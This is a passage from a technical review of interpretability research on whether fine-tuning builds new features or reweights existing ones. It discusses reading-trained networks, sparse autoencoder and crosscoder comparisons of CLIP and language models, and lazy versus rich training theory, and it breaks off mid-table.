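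The researchers then tested what the word units in the French network encode. They showed each unit the letter it responded to most, placed among copies of a letter it did not respond to, and varied the letter's position in the string and the string's position in the image. Some units responded to the letter at a fixed place in the image, and others to the letter at a fixed place in the word, such as first or last, wherever the word appeared in their field of view.

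| Layer | Word-selective units | Of these, tuned to a place in the image | Of these, tuned to a place in the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.02% | 100% | none |
| V2 | 0.6% | 46.5% | 7.8% |
| V4 | 1.76% | 56% | 11.8% |
| IT | 3.61% | 20.8% | 37.3% |
| Average of IT | 13.6% | 3.4% | 83.1% |

The remaining units responded to their letter anywhere or had mixed preferences. In V2 and V4, the units that seemed to prefer the first letter of a word in fact detected a letter with a blank space beside it. When the researchers put spaces between all the letters, these units also responded to letters in the middle. Units in IT did not, so by that stage the network was encoding the letter's place in the word.

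Agrawal and Dehaene traced the connections between units to find out how some come to prefer letters in particular positions. One IT unit that preferred words beginning with G got excitatory input from V4 units that detect G almost anywhere, and from others that respond to several round letters, including G and O, when the letter has a space on its left. V4 units with other letter preferences inhibited it. Units that prefer letters in the middle of a word had that preference partly because units that detect letters next to a space inhibited them.

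The IT unit regroups features that V4, the layer below, already provides. The more interesting comparison is with the same IT layer in the illiterate network. The layer just before the readout averages each IT response over the whole image and so discards position. If IT detected only single letters and spaces, STOP and POTS would produce the same averages, because they contain the same letters and have blanks at both ends, and no readout could tell them apart, however it weighted the features. The network has to combine the S with the space on its left before the averaging, and the literate networks do this.

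It is less clear whether the illiterate networks also did this to some extent. A curve with blank background on one side is common in photographs, so a network trained on objects might respond to something like it. Rajalingham and colleagues found that they could already read out letter pairs and words from a related network, trained only on photographs, about as well as from the monkeys' cortex. The new units were not specific to the trained script. The network that learned English also gained units that responded to Malayalam, which has rounded shapes like English, and had fewer that responded to Chinese. Agrawal and Dehaene point out that a unit selective for the letter O might respond to a ball.

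Later work has examined which units training recruits and how closely the trained network resembles a brain. *Topographic Neural Networks show neural recycling of labile units during reading acquisition*, a student thesis, reports that units with no clear preference and units that preferred faces became word-selective when a network learned to read. Van Vliet, Rinkinen and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional networks can model the functional modulation of the MEG responses*, found that the internal states of a network trained on words correlate with three components of the brain's magnetic response during reading. These findings make such networks more plausible as models of readers, but a correlation with the trained brain doesn't show what either system could represent before it learned to read.

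Detectors for a letter's place in a word are the best candidates for new features among these cases. They combine a letter with its surroundings in a way that separate letter features cannot replace, and they became far more common with training. The evidence still lacks a test of whether a linear readout of the illiterate network can detect something like "the first letter is S" in words shown in new places and fonts. Learning to read added a feature only if that readout fails and the same readout of the literate network succeeds.

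## Feature-by-feature comparisons with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can identify features encoded in combinations of units, which a comparison of single units would miss. A researcher can train one on the base model and then check which of the learned features the fine-tuned model still uses.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's responses as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Each item is a direction, meaning a particular mixture of the layer's units. If z is the layer's list of responses to an image, the autoencoder computes

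h = ReLU(Ez + c)

ẑ = Dh + b

The entries of h are the strengths of the items, the columns of D are their directions, and ẑ is the reconstruction of z. Training adjusts E, D, c and b to make this total small:

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + …)

The term before the plus sign is the reconstruction error. The term after it is a penalty that grows with the combined strength of the items, so training favours descriptions that use few of them. A common variant, TopK, drops this penalty and keeps only the k strongest items for each input.

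The two units in an earlier example respond with (s + y)/√2 and (s − y)/√2, where s is 1 for a striped bird and y is 1 for a yellow one. A striped bird with no yellow produces a response of 0.71 in both units. A dictionary with one item per unit needs both items at 0.71, a combined strength of 1.41. A single item that mixes the two units equally can reproduce the same responses at a strength of 1. If few birds are both striped and yellow, training will favour one item for stripes and another for yellow, although neither unit detects either feature by itself.

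Vision models seem to contain directions that match categories. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on every layer of DINOv2. ImageNet's classes belong to a hierarchy, so for each feature they found the narrowest group that contained every class the feature responded to, then calculated what share of that group the feature covered. Of the 491,520 features, 479 covered more than 99% of their group, compared with 6 of an equal number of random directions and none of the original units. One late layer had features for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. However, only about 0.1% of all features matched a group this closely.

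To study adaptation, a researcher trains the dictionary on the base model, freezes it, and feeds it the adapted model's responses from the same layer. If the same items respond more or less strongly than before, their gain has changed. If the reconstruction gets much worse, the responses may contain something that the dictionary lacks. An item that starts responding to a class only after adaptation is harder to interpret, because the base model already had that direction but training has changed which images activate it.

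### CLIP adapted with prompts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP's image encoder. They trained a sparse autoencoder, PatchSAE, on ImageNet photographs. It has 49,152 features and reads the output of the eleventh of the encoder's twelve layers. It processes each of the 196 patch tokens and the class token separately, so it can show where in an image a feature responds. One feature responds to a dog's nose, and another to the written word "milk".

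For the adapted model, Lim and colleagues used MaPLe, a prompt-based method that adds tokens to the first few layers of both the image and text encoders. In each of eleven datasets, the model had been trained on a few photographs from half of the classes, and they tested the two halves separately.

For each class, the researchers counted how many image patches activated each sparse autoencoder feature in CLIP and in the adapted model. They set an upper and a lower cut-off using the 50 and 100 highest values. In the table, a prominent feature is above the upper cut-off, and a newly prominent feature has risen from below the lower cut-off to above the upper one. The counts are normalised averages per class, for the classes used in training.

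| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Prominent in both | Newly prominent | No longer prominent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 56.3% | 88.1% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 92.6% | 97.5% | 11.25 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 66.6% | 81.1% | 10.90 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 21.7% | 31.2% | 10.10 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.1% | 75.2% | 8.85 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
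| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.6% | 73.1% | 6.90 | 4.10 | 0.50 |

On flowers, accuracy rose by almost 32 points while the prominent items stayed nearly the same. Satellite images were the clearest exception: an average of 4.1 items per class became prominent, while 6.9 stayed prominent. In the examples Lim and colleagues examined, the newly prominent items were relevant to the satellite classes and those that dropped out were not. They regard this as an early sign that adaptation may sometimes improve what the model detects, and leave the question for later work.

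A change in gain may not show up in the counts. Every patch above the activation threshold counts the same, however strong its response, so an item's response could double in strength without changing its count.

### The masking test and the untrained classes

Prominent items might have no effect on the model's answers, so Lim and colleagues also tested their influence. They replaced the responses at layer eleven with PatchSAE's reconstruction, switched some items off, and ran the remaining layers. On ImageNet, CLIP scored 68.3% with its own responses, 64.8% with the full reconstruction, and 0.1%, or chance, with every item off. Accuracy fell sharply when they switched off the items most active for a class, but changed little when they switched off the same number of random items, unless that number was large.

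They then kept only a few of each class's most active features and compared CLIP with the adapted model. The adapted model was consistently more accurate with the same number of features, and it hardly mattered which model's activations were used to choose them. In some flower and satellite examples, similar features were active in both models, but only the adapted model gave the right answer. Choosing features by class may give the network a hint about the answer, but both models would get the same hint.

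Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly builds new connections from existing features to classes. Those connections could largely be a new readout, since CLIP uses encoded class names to classify images and MaPLe changes those encodings by adding tokens to the text encoder. The masking test switches the image and text encoders together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the image encoder. Combining the adapted image encoder with CLIP's original text encodings would help separate the two encoders' contributions.

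Results on the untrained classes give some support to the idea of new connections. Accuracy on the flowers left out of training fell from 69.3% to 68.4%, when it should have risen if the prompts had made flowers in general easier to tell apart. Across the eleven datasets, accuracy rose by 2 to 32 points on the trained classes, but on the untrained classes it rose by at most 4 points and fell in four datasets.

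The untrained satellite classes also gained 2.3 newly prominent items each on average, but accuracy on them fell from 62.4% to 55.8%. New dictionary activity is therefore not always useful to the model, and some of it may be a side effect of training on the other classes.

PatchSAE's dictionary contains only directions that were useful for reconstructing CLIP's responses to ImageNet, which is a more serious limitation for the question of new features. If the prompts produced a detector for something else, no item would represent it, and it would appear as reconstruction error or as weak activity in unrelated items. Lim and colleagues trained a second dictionary on an adapted model and got consistent results in the masking test. But that model had been adapted to ImageNet, where only 0.12 items per trained class became newly prominent, so a dictionary trained on the model adapted to satellite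 images would be a harder test.

The result also applies only to adaptation with prompts, which leaves CLIP's weights fixed. Lim and colleagues chose this method partly because it let them use one dictionary for both models, and they leave full fine-tuning for future study.

### When all the weights can change

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They trained all the weights of the same CLIP image encoder, together with a linear readout, on ImageNet. Their result looks like the opposite of Lim and colleagues' finding. Their autoencoder has 2,048 items, reads the encoder's final output and keeps the 16 strongest items for each image. They compared the fine-tuned encoder with the base model on three measures.

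- **CKA** was 0.40, where 1 would mean that the two models arrange the images in the same way.
- **Feature overlap** was 0.19. For each image, this is the number of items active in both models divided by the number of active items overall, and Morelli and colleagues report the average. With 16 active items per model, about three are shared if "overall" means one model's 16, or about five if it means every item active in either model.
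- **Unexplained variance** was 1.28, compared with 0.22 for the base model. This is the dictionary's squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the encoder's outputs:

Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

Here z̄ is the average output over all images. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and predicting z̄ for every image scores 1. The old dictionary therefore did worse on the fine-tuned model than predicting z̄ every time.

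Morelli and colleagues describe this as the erasure of about 80% of the model's semantic concepts. That conclusion is too strong, because a fixed dictionary can fail even when no concept has appeared or disappeared.

Suppose one item lies along the direction for stripes and another along the direction for yellow, and training swaps the two directions. The encoder still carries the same information, and CKA stays at 1. But every striped bird now activates the item for yellow. For a bird with only one of the markings, the overlap falls from 1 to 0, even though the reconstruction is perfect.

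The reconstruction can also fail when no information is lost. Suppose training adds the same vector to the output for every image. A readout can cancel this by changing its constant term, but the old dictionary has to reconstruct the added vector too. If it misses that vector completely, and the vector's squared length equals the variance of the outputs, unexplained variance would rise by 1, from 0.22 to 1.22, which is close to what Morelli and colleagues measured.

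Swapped or rotated directions can't be the whole explanation, because CKA fell to 0.40. Changes in the gain of existing features could explain the rest, since they can lower CKA sharply without adding a feature.

The fine-tuned model's behaviour suggests that most of the useful directions survived fine-tuning and did not move far. Morelli and colleagues include results for encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet and then tested on four other image collections, with CLIP's original text encodings as the readout. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 86.7% to 83.1%. Because the readout was not retrained, it could hardly have worked so well if most of those directions had been lost or moved far. The result comes from an earlier paper's training run, so it may not describe exactly the encoder whose overlap was 0.19.

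In language models, a dictionary can be refitted to a model that has been fine-tuned. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary on four language models, giving each its own encoder and decoder. They then froze the dictionary and added an instruction-tuned version of one of the models, fitting only a new encoder and decoder. The shared dictionary explained about as much of the new model's variance as an autoencoder trained for that model alone (a ratio of 1.006), and its items tended to respond to the same text as in the original four models. If fine-tuned vision models behave similarly, an old item may still correspond to something in the network after the item's direction has changed. The study doesn't report how well the dictionary would have fitted without the new encoder and decoder.

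### Fine-tuning that favours existing features

Morelli and colleagues also tried to prevent these changes. Their method, SAE-FT, runs each training image through both the model being fine-tuned and a frozen copy of the base model, and adds two penalties to the usual training objective.

One penalty is ‖Δz − DΔh‖², where Δz is the difference between the two models' outputs, D is the dictionary, and Δh is the difference in the strengths of the dictionary items. It is zero when the differences in strength account for the whole difference in outputs.

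The other penalty is the total strength of the items that were inactive in the base model for that image, divided by the number of items in the dictionary. An item that was already active can grow or shrink without adding to this penalty. The penalty is calculated separately for each image, so an item that the base model uses for other images still counts as an addition if it was inactive for this one.

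The table compares SAE-FT with ordinary fine-tuning and with two simpler ways of keeping the model close to the base model. The last column averages accuracy over four altered versions of ImageNet, which contain artistic renditions, sketches, unusually difficult photographs and newly collected photographs. The accuracy figures for ordinary fine-tuning and weight averaging come from earlier papers.

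| Version of CLIP | CKA with base | Feature overlap | Unexplained variance | ImageNet accuracy | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.19 | 1.28 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Fine-tuned weights averaged with base weights | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Penalty on any change in the output | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
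| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

SAE-FT reached higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning while leaving the arrangement of images almost unchanged, so the large changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes were unnecessary for this task. In one example, the base model mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. Its strongest feature was associated with schooners and its second strongest with pirate ships. SAE-FT kept both features but reversed their order. Across the test images, the total feature strength also became concentrated in fewer features.

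Part of the 14.6-point improvement over the base model probably required no change to the features. The base model scored 68.3% with a readout built from encoded class names rather than trained on ImageNet. Olson and colleagues reached 79.7% by training only a linear readout on a fixed CLIP encoder, though it may have been a different version. When they gave the readout the dictionary's item strengths instead of the encoder's output, it reached 81.9%.

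The dictionary was also not essential to SAE-FT's success. Penalising any change in the output, without reference to features, gave 82.8% on ImageNet and 64.5% on the altered versions, nearly the same as SAE-FT. The difference was clearer on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife-camera photographs on which the base model does very poorly. On images unlike those in training, SAE-FT had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms, of 38.1, compared with 34.7 for the general penalty and 35.6 for ordinary fine-tuning.

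These results show that the final output can stay close to the base model's, but they don't prove that fine-tuning only reweighted features. The penalties discourage new items but don't prevent them, and an overlap of 0.78 means that some items still changed. A high CKA doesn't rule out new features either, because adding one can leave CKA almost unchanged.

A subtler problem is that SAE-FT restricts which directions the output uses, but not how the network computes their strengths. Suppose an item for striped heads responds equally to sparrows and buntings in the base model. Training could strengthen its response to sparrows and weaken its response to buntings without adding to the second penalty. The network would then have to distinguish the two birds earlier in its processing, perhaps with a newly learned detector. A true change of gain would multiply the item's response by the same factor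 for every bird.

Whether a feature counts as existing also depends on the dictionary. When Morelli and colleagues doubled the dictionary's size to 4,096 items without retuning the penalties, accuracy on the difficult photographs fell from 52.6% to 48.3%.

### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder avoids treating the base model's directions as the standard. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as a way to learn one dictionary from two models at once. In the version that Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Delta-Crosscoder*, the calculation for a base model (1) and a fine-tuned model (2) is

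h = TopK(½(E₁z₁ + E₂z₂))

ẑ₁ = D₁h

ẑ₂ = D₂h

Each item has a single strength but two directions, d₁ in the base model and d₂ in the fine-tuned one. If training only moves a feature to a new direction, the crosscoder can still represent it with one item. To decide whether an item is shared, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

R = ‖d₁‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models have the feature. A value near 1 indicates that only the base model has it, and a value near 0 indicates that only the fine-tuned model does.

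An extreme ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is new. If fine-tuning makes an existing feature nine times as strong, the lengths might be 1 and 9, which gives a ratio of 0.1. The feature would look almost exclusive to the fine-tuned model, although only its strength had changed.

The sparsity penalty in a crosscoder can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Kassem and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who identified two artefacts of this kind, shrinkage and latent decoupling, in crosscoders that penalise total strength. In shrinkage, the penalty further weakens contributions that are already weak. A feature that is faint in the base model can lose its direction there altogether and then appear to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

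In decoupling, the crosscoder represents a feature common to both models as two separate items, one for each model. Suppose the penalty multiplies each item's strength by the combined length of its two directions. One shared item of strength 1, with two directions of length 1, has a penalty of 2. Two exclusive items of strength 1, each with a single direction of length 1, also have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared item. Limiting the number of active items, as TopK does, favors the shared item because it counts as one item instead of two.

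Crosscoders can also err in the other direction. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) point out that an item reduces reconstruction error most when it helps with both models, so ordinary crosscoders favour shared items. To counter this, they reserve some items for each model and fix those items' directions in the other model at zero. On artificial data, where they knew which features were exclusive, this version found more of the truly exclusive features but usually also reported more false ones. The extra false positives may be acceptable when screening a model for dangerous behaviour, but they make the method less helpful for deciding whether fine-tuning created a feature.

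Kassem and colleagues designed a method for narrow fine-tuning, which makes small changes that an ordinary crosscoder can miss. They set aside 80% of the dictionary for items that may differ between the models, and trained those items to predict the difference between the two models' responses. The method found items that affected the trained behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models they tested, while an earlier method succeeded in six. When they compared two identical copies of a model as a check, every ratio for the items set aside fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce false differences.

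One of their experiments bears directly on whether such items are new. Their method found an item linked to false facts about baking that a model had learned from invented documents. When they added that item's direction to the base model's activations, the model began to agree that bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it had previously denied. The base model's later layers could evidently respond to this direction before fine-tuning. But the researchers supplied the signal themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model would ever have produced it from its own input.

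These crosscoder results all come from language models. Ognev and colleagues name two related methods, USAE and SPARC, that built shared dictionaries for several vision or multimodal models before SharedSAE did so for language models. A crosscoder's equations aren't specific to text, so the same method could compare CLIP with a fine-tuned copy. The corrections for false exclusives would need to be tested again on images, where common and rare features may occur in different proportions than in text.

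### Spatial features in a language model that learns to use images

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-More, which passes the output of a CLIP image encoder to the language model Llama 3.1. Further training teaches the language model to answer questions about pictures. The researchers looked for changes inside the language model, not the image encoder.

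To account for moving directions, the researchers refitted the dictionary. They took autoencoders trained on the original language model and continued training them on LLaVA-More's responses to 50,000 image-question pairs. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary, so they could measure the angle between its old and new directions. They called a feature adapted if its direction was among the 25% that turned most and it was active when the model processed visual questions. About 5% of features met both conditions.

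That percentage doesn't measure how much the model changed, because some features will always be in the top quarter by rotation, even if none has rotated far. Training an autoencoder further can also shift its directions slightly, even when the underlying model stays the same.

Naghashyar and colleagues then looked for features that responded more often to questions about position, such as whether one thing is to the left of or behind another. To exclude features that responded only to those words, they replaced the questions with neutral requests to describe where things were, and kept the features that still responded.

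To test whether the model used these items, they removed one direction at a time from its responses to the text. Removing an item linked to "above" lowered accuracy on questions about that relation by 15.5 points, but accuracy on general questions by only 0.1. Removing any one of the six items with the largest effects lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 8 to 16 points and on general questions by no more than one point. Removing random items from the same layers had small or inconsistent effects.

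This is good evidence that the trained model uses particular directions for spatial relations, but weaker evidence that training created them. Llama was trained on a great deal of text about things being above or beside each other before it was given any images, so multimodal training may have connected image information to features it already had for those relations. Applying the neutral requests and the removal test to the language model before multimodal training wouldn't settle this, because it could not yet interpret the image tokens. A better comparison would use written descriptions of the same scenes. The study also covers only one model.

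### How far the CLIP results agree

Lim and colleagues started from the same type of CLIP encoder as Morelli and colleagues, but their experiments differ in almost every other way. Lim and colleagues used MaPLe, which trained on a few photographs per class and kept the original weights fixed. Morelli and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, which went through more than a million photographs ten times and could change every weight. Lim and colleagues applied their dictionary, PatchSAE, to the eleventh layer, while Morelli and colleagues applied theirs to the final output, which has to fit the new classes most closely. Lim and colleagues also tested whether the same dictionary items were prominent for a class as a whole, which can remain true even when the active items change for individual photographs.

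Any of these differences might explain why one comparison found nearly all the prominent items intact and the other found an overlap of 19%. The results are less consistent on how much unconstrained training changes a model, but both indicate that large accuracy gains are possible without much change in the features that CLIP's output already uses. Prompts raised accuracy on most of the eleven datasets with little change in the prominent items, and SAE-FT outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet while staying close to the base model.

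Prompts changed the prominent items most on EuroSAT, plausibly because its satellite images are so unlike ordinary photographs. This makes satellite images look like the best counterexample, but Morelli and colleagues also tested SAE-FT on FMoW, another satellite collection. SAE-FT reached 69.2%, compared with 68.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 20.4% for the base model, so discouraging the use of additional items did no harm there.

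The two satellite experiments used dictionaries trained on different images. Morelli and colleagues trained theirs on the base model's responses to the satellite images, while PatchSAE was trained on ImageNet. Some items may therefore have become prominent on EuroSAT because PatchSAE's dictionary described satellite images poorly from the start.

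## What decides whether fine-tuning builds or reweights

Ordinary fine-tuning changed the output of Morelli and colleagues' CLIP encoder much more than the task required. Theorists have studied what controls the size of such changes, mostly in networks small enough to analyse exactly. They distinguish lazy training, in which a network learns the new task while its weights and hidden features hardly change, from rich training, in which the hidden features change substantially.

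### Lazy and rich training

A network behaves almost linearly if its weights change little enough. Let θ₀ be the weights before fine-tuning and Δθ the change that training makes to them. The output for an image x is then approximately

f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·Δθ

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) contains, for each weight in the network, the rate at which the output for x changes as that weight increases. In a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights θ₀, these rates act as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how much each one counts. Every network stays close to this approximation at the beginning of training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training lazy when the network stays close to it until training stops.

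A linear probe is a special case, because the gradient feature for a readout weight is the response that the weight multiplies. Training all the weights lazily makes many more gradient features available, so it can succeed where a probe fails. One example is the category of birds with exactly one of two markings, a and b. Suppose the base model has two identical units, both ReLU(a + b − 0.5), and a readout that multiplies one by 100 and the other by −100, so that they cancel. Fine-tuning can then detect the category by changing the units very slightly, to ReLU(0.995a + 0.995b − 0.49) and ReLU(1.005a + 1.005b − 0.51).

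| a | b | Both units before | Positive unit after | Negative unit after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

No response has moved by more than 0.005, yet the output now identifies the category perfectly. A linear readout of the old units could not have done this, so by the linear standard the layer has a new feature. Lazy training reweights gradient features, which is not the same as reweighting a layer's responses. A small change in a layer can greatly change the output if the readout amplifies it.

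The size of the readout also helps determine the regime. With readout weights of 1 and −1, the same solution would need changes to the units 100 times as large. The positive unit would then start responding to birds with neither marking, the linear approximation would fail, and training would have to reach a different solution. Chizat and colleagues prove more generally that if a network's output starts at zero, multiplying that output by a factor α shrinks the weight changes in proportion to 1/α. Conversely, *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024), a tutorial on wide networks, explains that rich training requires small outputs at the start.

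Large initial weights also favour lazy training, according to *From Lazy to Rich* (2024). The balance between layers matters too, and *Get rich quick* (2024) analyses how each layer's initial variance and learning rate affect the transition out of lazy training. A high learning rate can quickly take a network beyond the region where the approximation holds, but a low one can also do so over a long run because small steps add up. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) proposes that some networks first memorise their training examples lazily and only later learn features that work on new ones.

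Lazy training can make networks perform worse. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks to imitate one with three hidden units. Networks that started with small weights found the three features, while those that started with large weights fitted the training data without finding them and did worse on new data. Convolutional networks for images also performed worse when trained lazily.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested whether CLIP fine-tunes lazily. They fine-tuned its image encoder separately on eight tasks, including cars, textures and satellite images, then applied each set of weight changes to the linear approximation. Task accuracy was much lower than with the fine-tuned network, so training had not been lazy.

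Adding the weight changes from all eight tasks to a single ViT-L/14 model raised average accuracy from 64.4% to 85.1% with the real network, but only to 75.2% with its linear approximation. The linear part supplied about half of the improvement for this model and less than two-fifths for the smaller ViT-B/32.

Some language models seem to stay closer to the lazy regime. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) places fine-tuning in this regime when it is regularised to discourage large changes. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that similarities between examples, computed from gradient features, change in size during fine-tuning but keep a stable pattern, and interprets this as amplification of existing features.

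Leaving the lazy regime doesn't prove that a model has built anything useful. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) distinguishes a weak definition of feature learning, which requires only that the gradient features change, from a stricter one, which requires that they match the task better. A network could meet even the stricter definition by amplifying features it already had.

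### How an untrained readout distorts features

Fine-tuning usually begins with a new readout whose weights are random or zero. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, show why this can damage good features. They analyse a network with two linear layers, and a version with one hidden unit is enough to follow the mechanism:

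score = v(B₁x₁ + B₂x₂)

Suppose the correct score for a bird is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is the barring on its wing and x₂ is the stripe over its eye. Pretraining has already set B₁ and B₂ to 1, so the features are perfect and the readout v only has to become 1. But leaves hide the bird's head in every fine-tuning photograph, so x₂ is zero.

1. The readout starts at v = 0, and the score for a barred wing is too low.
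2. Gradient descent raises v. As soon as v is above zero, it also raises B₁, because both changes reduce the error.
3. B₂ stays at 1, because it has no effect on any training image.
4. With very small steps, B₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. Training ends when vB₁ = 1, which happens at B₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79.
5. A new bird that shows only the eye stripe now scores 0.79 instead of 1.

A worse starting readout does more damage. If v starts at 3, training ends with v at about 2.85 and B₁ at about 0.35, and the eye stripe scores 2.85. Training a linear probe keeps B₁ and B₂ fixed and gives v = 1, which is correct for both markings. Fine-tuning after the probe changes nothing, because no error remains.

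In this example, the hidden unit ends up mixing wing and eye information differently. A linear readout of the old unit couldn't reproduce the new mixture, so the unit counts as a new feature at its layer, even though the change only made the model worse.

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on real images, using ResNet-50 networks and, for ImageNet, a CLIP vision transformer. They tested each model on familiar images, which were new but resembled the training images, and on shifted images, which differed from them. In one shifted test, models that had learned "bear" from black bears and sloth bears had to recognise brown bears and polar bears. The averages cover six familiar and ten shifted test sets, including some from DomainNet and FMoW, a collection of satellite images.

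| Test images | Readout only | All weights | Readout first, then all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, average | 82.9% | 85.1% | 85.7% |
| Shifted, average | 66.2% | 59.3% | 68.9% |
| DomainNet, sketches (familiar) | 89.4% | 84.5% | 91.6% |
| DomainNet, other styles (shifted) | 79.7% | 55.5% | 80.7% |
| FMoW, North America (familiar) | 49.1% | 56.5% | 51.8% |
| FMoW, Africa and Europe (shifted) | 36.6% | 32.0% | 36.8% |

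Full fine-tuning was about two points more accurate than a new readout on familiar images, but about seven points less accurate on shifted ones. Overtraining wasn't the main reason for the lower accuracy on shifted images. Even with the stopping point and learning rate that worked best on those images, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the readout.

Training the readout first gave the best average accuracy on both familiar and shifted images, and it changed the features much less. On the animal images, full fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. When the readout was trained first, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009. Most of the movement in full fine-tuning was therefore unnecessary for accuracy on these images.

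The linear model explains only part of this. In the model, features in directions absent from training don't move at all, but in the real network the features of shifted images moved almost 90% as far as those of familiar ones. FMoW is also an exception, because full fine-tuning was clearly best on its familiar images. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features may not have been good enough for that dataset.

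*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) gives another reason why training the readout first helps. A trained readout has larger weights as well as more accurate predictions, and the paper argues that both reduce distortion. This agrees with the example of the two cancelling units, where tiny changes were enough because the readout was large.

### When one feature is missing

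The remedy works less well if the base model lacks something the task needs. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a target that is the sum of several ReLU features. The base model already has all but one of them, plus a spare unit with very small weights pointing in a random direction.

The method trains the readout much faster than the hidden layer, so the readout is always close to the best one for the current features. The spare unit responds weakly, so it gets a large readout weight to compensate. This amplifies the error signal it receives, and its direction changes at a rate inversely proportional to the square of the size of its input weights. A unit with input weights a hundredth as large as another's can turn 10,000 times as fast. The spare unit therefore learns the missing feature before the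 old features change noticeably.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that the number of examples needed for fine-tuning grows with the number of inputs but not with the number of features the model already has. If the model had to learn every feature from scratch, the number would grow with both. So pretraining can help a model build a feature it didn't learn during pretraining.

In a simulation with 20 old features, one missing feature and 4,000 examples, a linear probe could not reduce the error below a certain level. Full fine-tuning fitted the training data but distorted the old features. Training the readout first only delayed the distortion, because the best readout without the missing feature compensates by giving the old features the wrong weights. Those weights have to change as the network learns the missing feature, and the old features change with them. Either training the layers at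 different speeds or penalizing changes to the hidden weights preserved the old features almost perfectly.

This is the clearest demonstration that fine-tuning can create a feature, but it depends on favorable conditions. The proof requires unrelated features, a spare unit and many more inputs than features. The simulation relaxed the requirement that features be unrelated, but its network still had only two layers. Kumar and colleagues got good results by training the readout first, which suggests that missing features weren't a major problem on most of their image collections.

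### Selecting a few existing features

Fine-tuning can also make a model rely on fewer features. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, analyse diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own hidden weight and readout weight. The product of the two, β, determines how much that input affects the output. Many choices of β can fit a small training set, and gradient descent selects among them as if it were minimising a penalty on β.

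For an input that pretraining made very strong, the penalty is proportional to β² divided by the input's pretrained strength. Suppose two equally strong inputs carry the same information and their β's must add up to 1. Using only one gives a penalty of 1 unit, while splitting β equally gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so training spreads β across both. For an input that pretraining didn't use, the penalty is proportional to β, so splitting doesn't reduce it, and training tends to settle on a few inputs.

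Lippl and Lindsey call the regime between these extremes nested feature selection. Fine-tuning still favors features from pretraining over others, but there is little advantage in using many of them, so it picks out a small subset. The preference for pretrained features trades off against the preference for using few features, so a network can't have both at full strength.

In one test, a ResNet-18 learned 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and was then fine-tuned to tell the other two apart. Shrinking all its weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy. The shrunken network ended up with fewer active dimensions than before, nearly all of them inherited from pretraining. A vision transformer showed this pattern without any rescaling, and both shrinking and enlarging its weights made it perform worse.

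*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to networks that start with different weight scales and identifies four regimes.

| | Prefers features from pretraining | Has no such preference |
|---|---|---|
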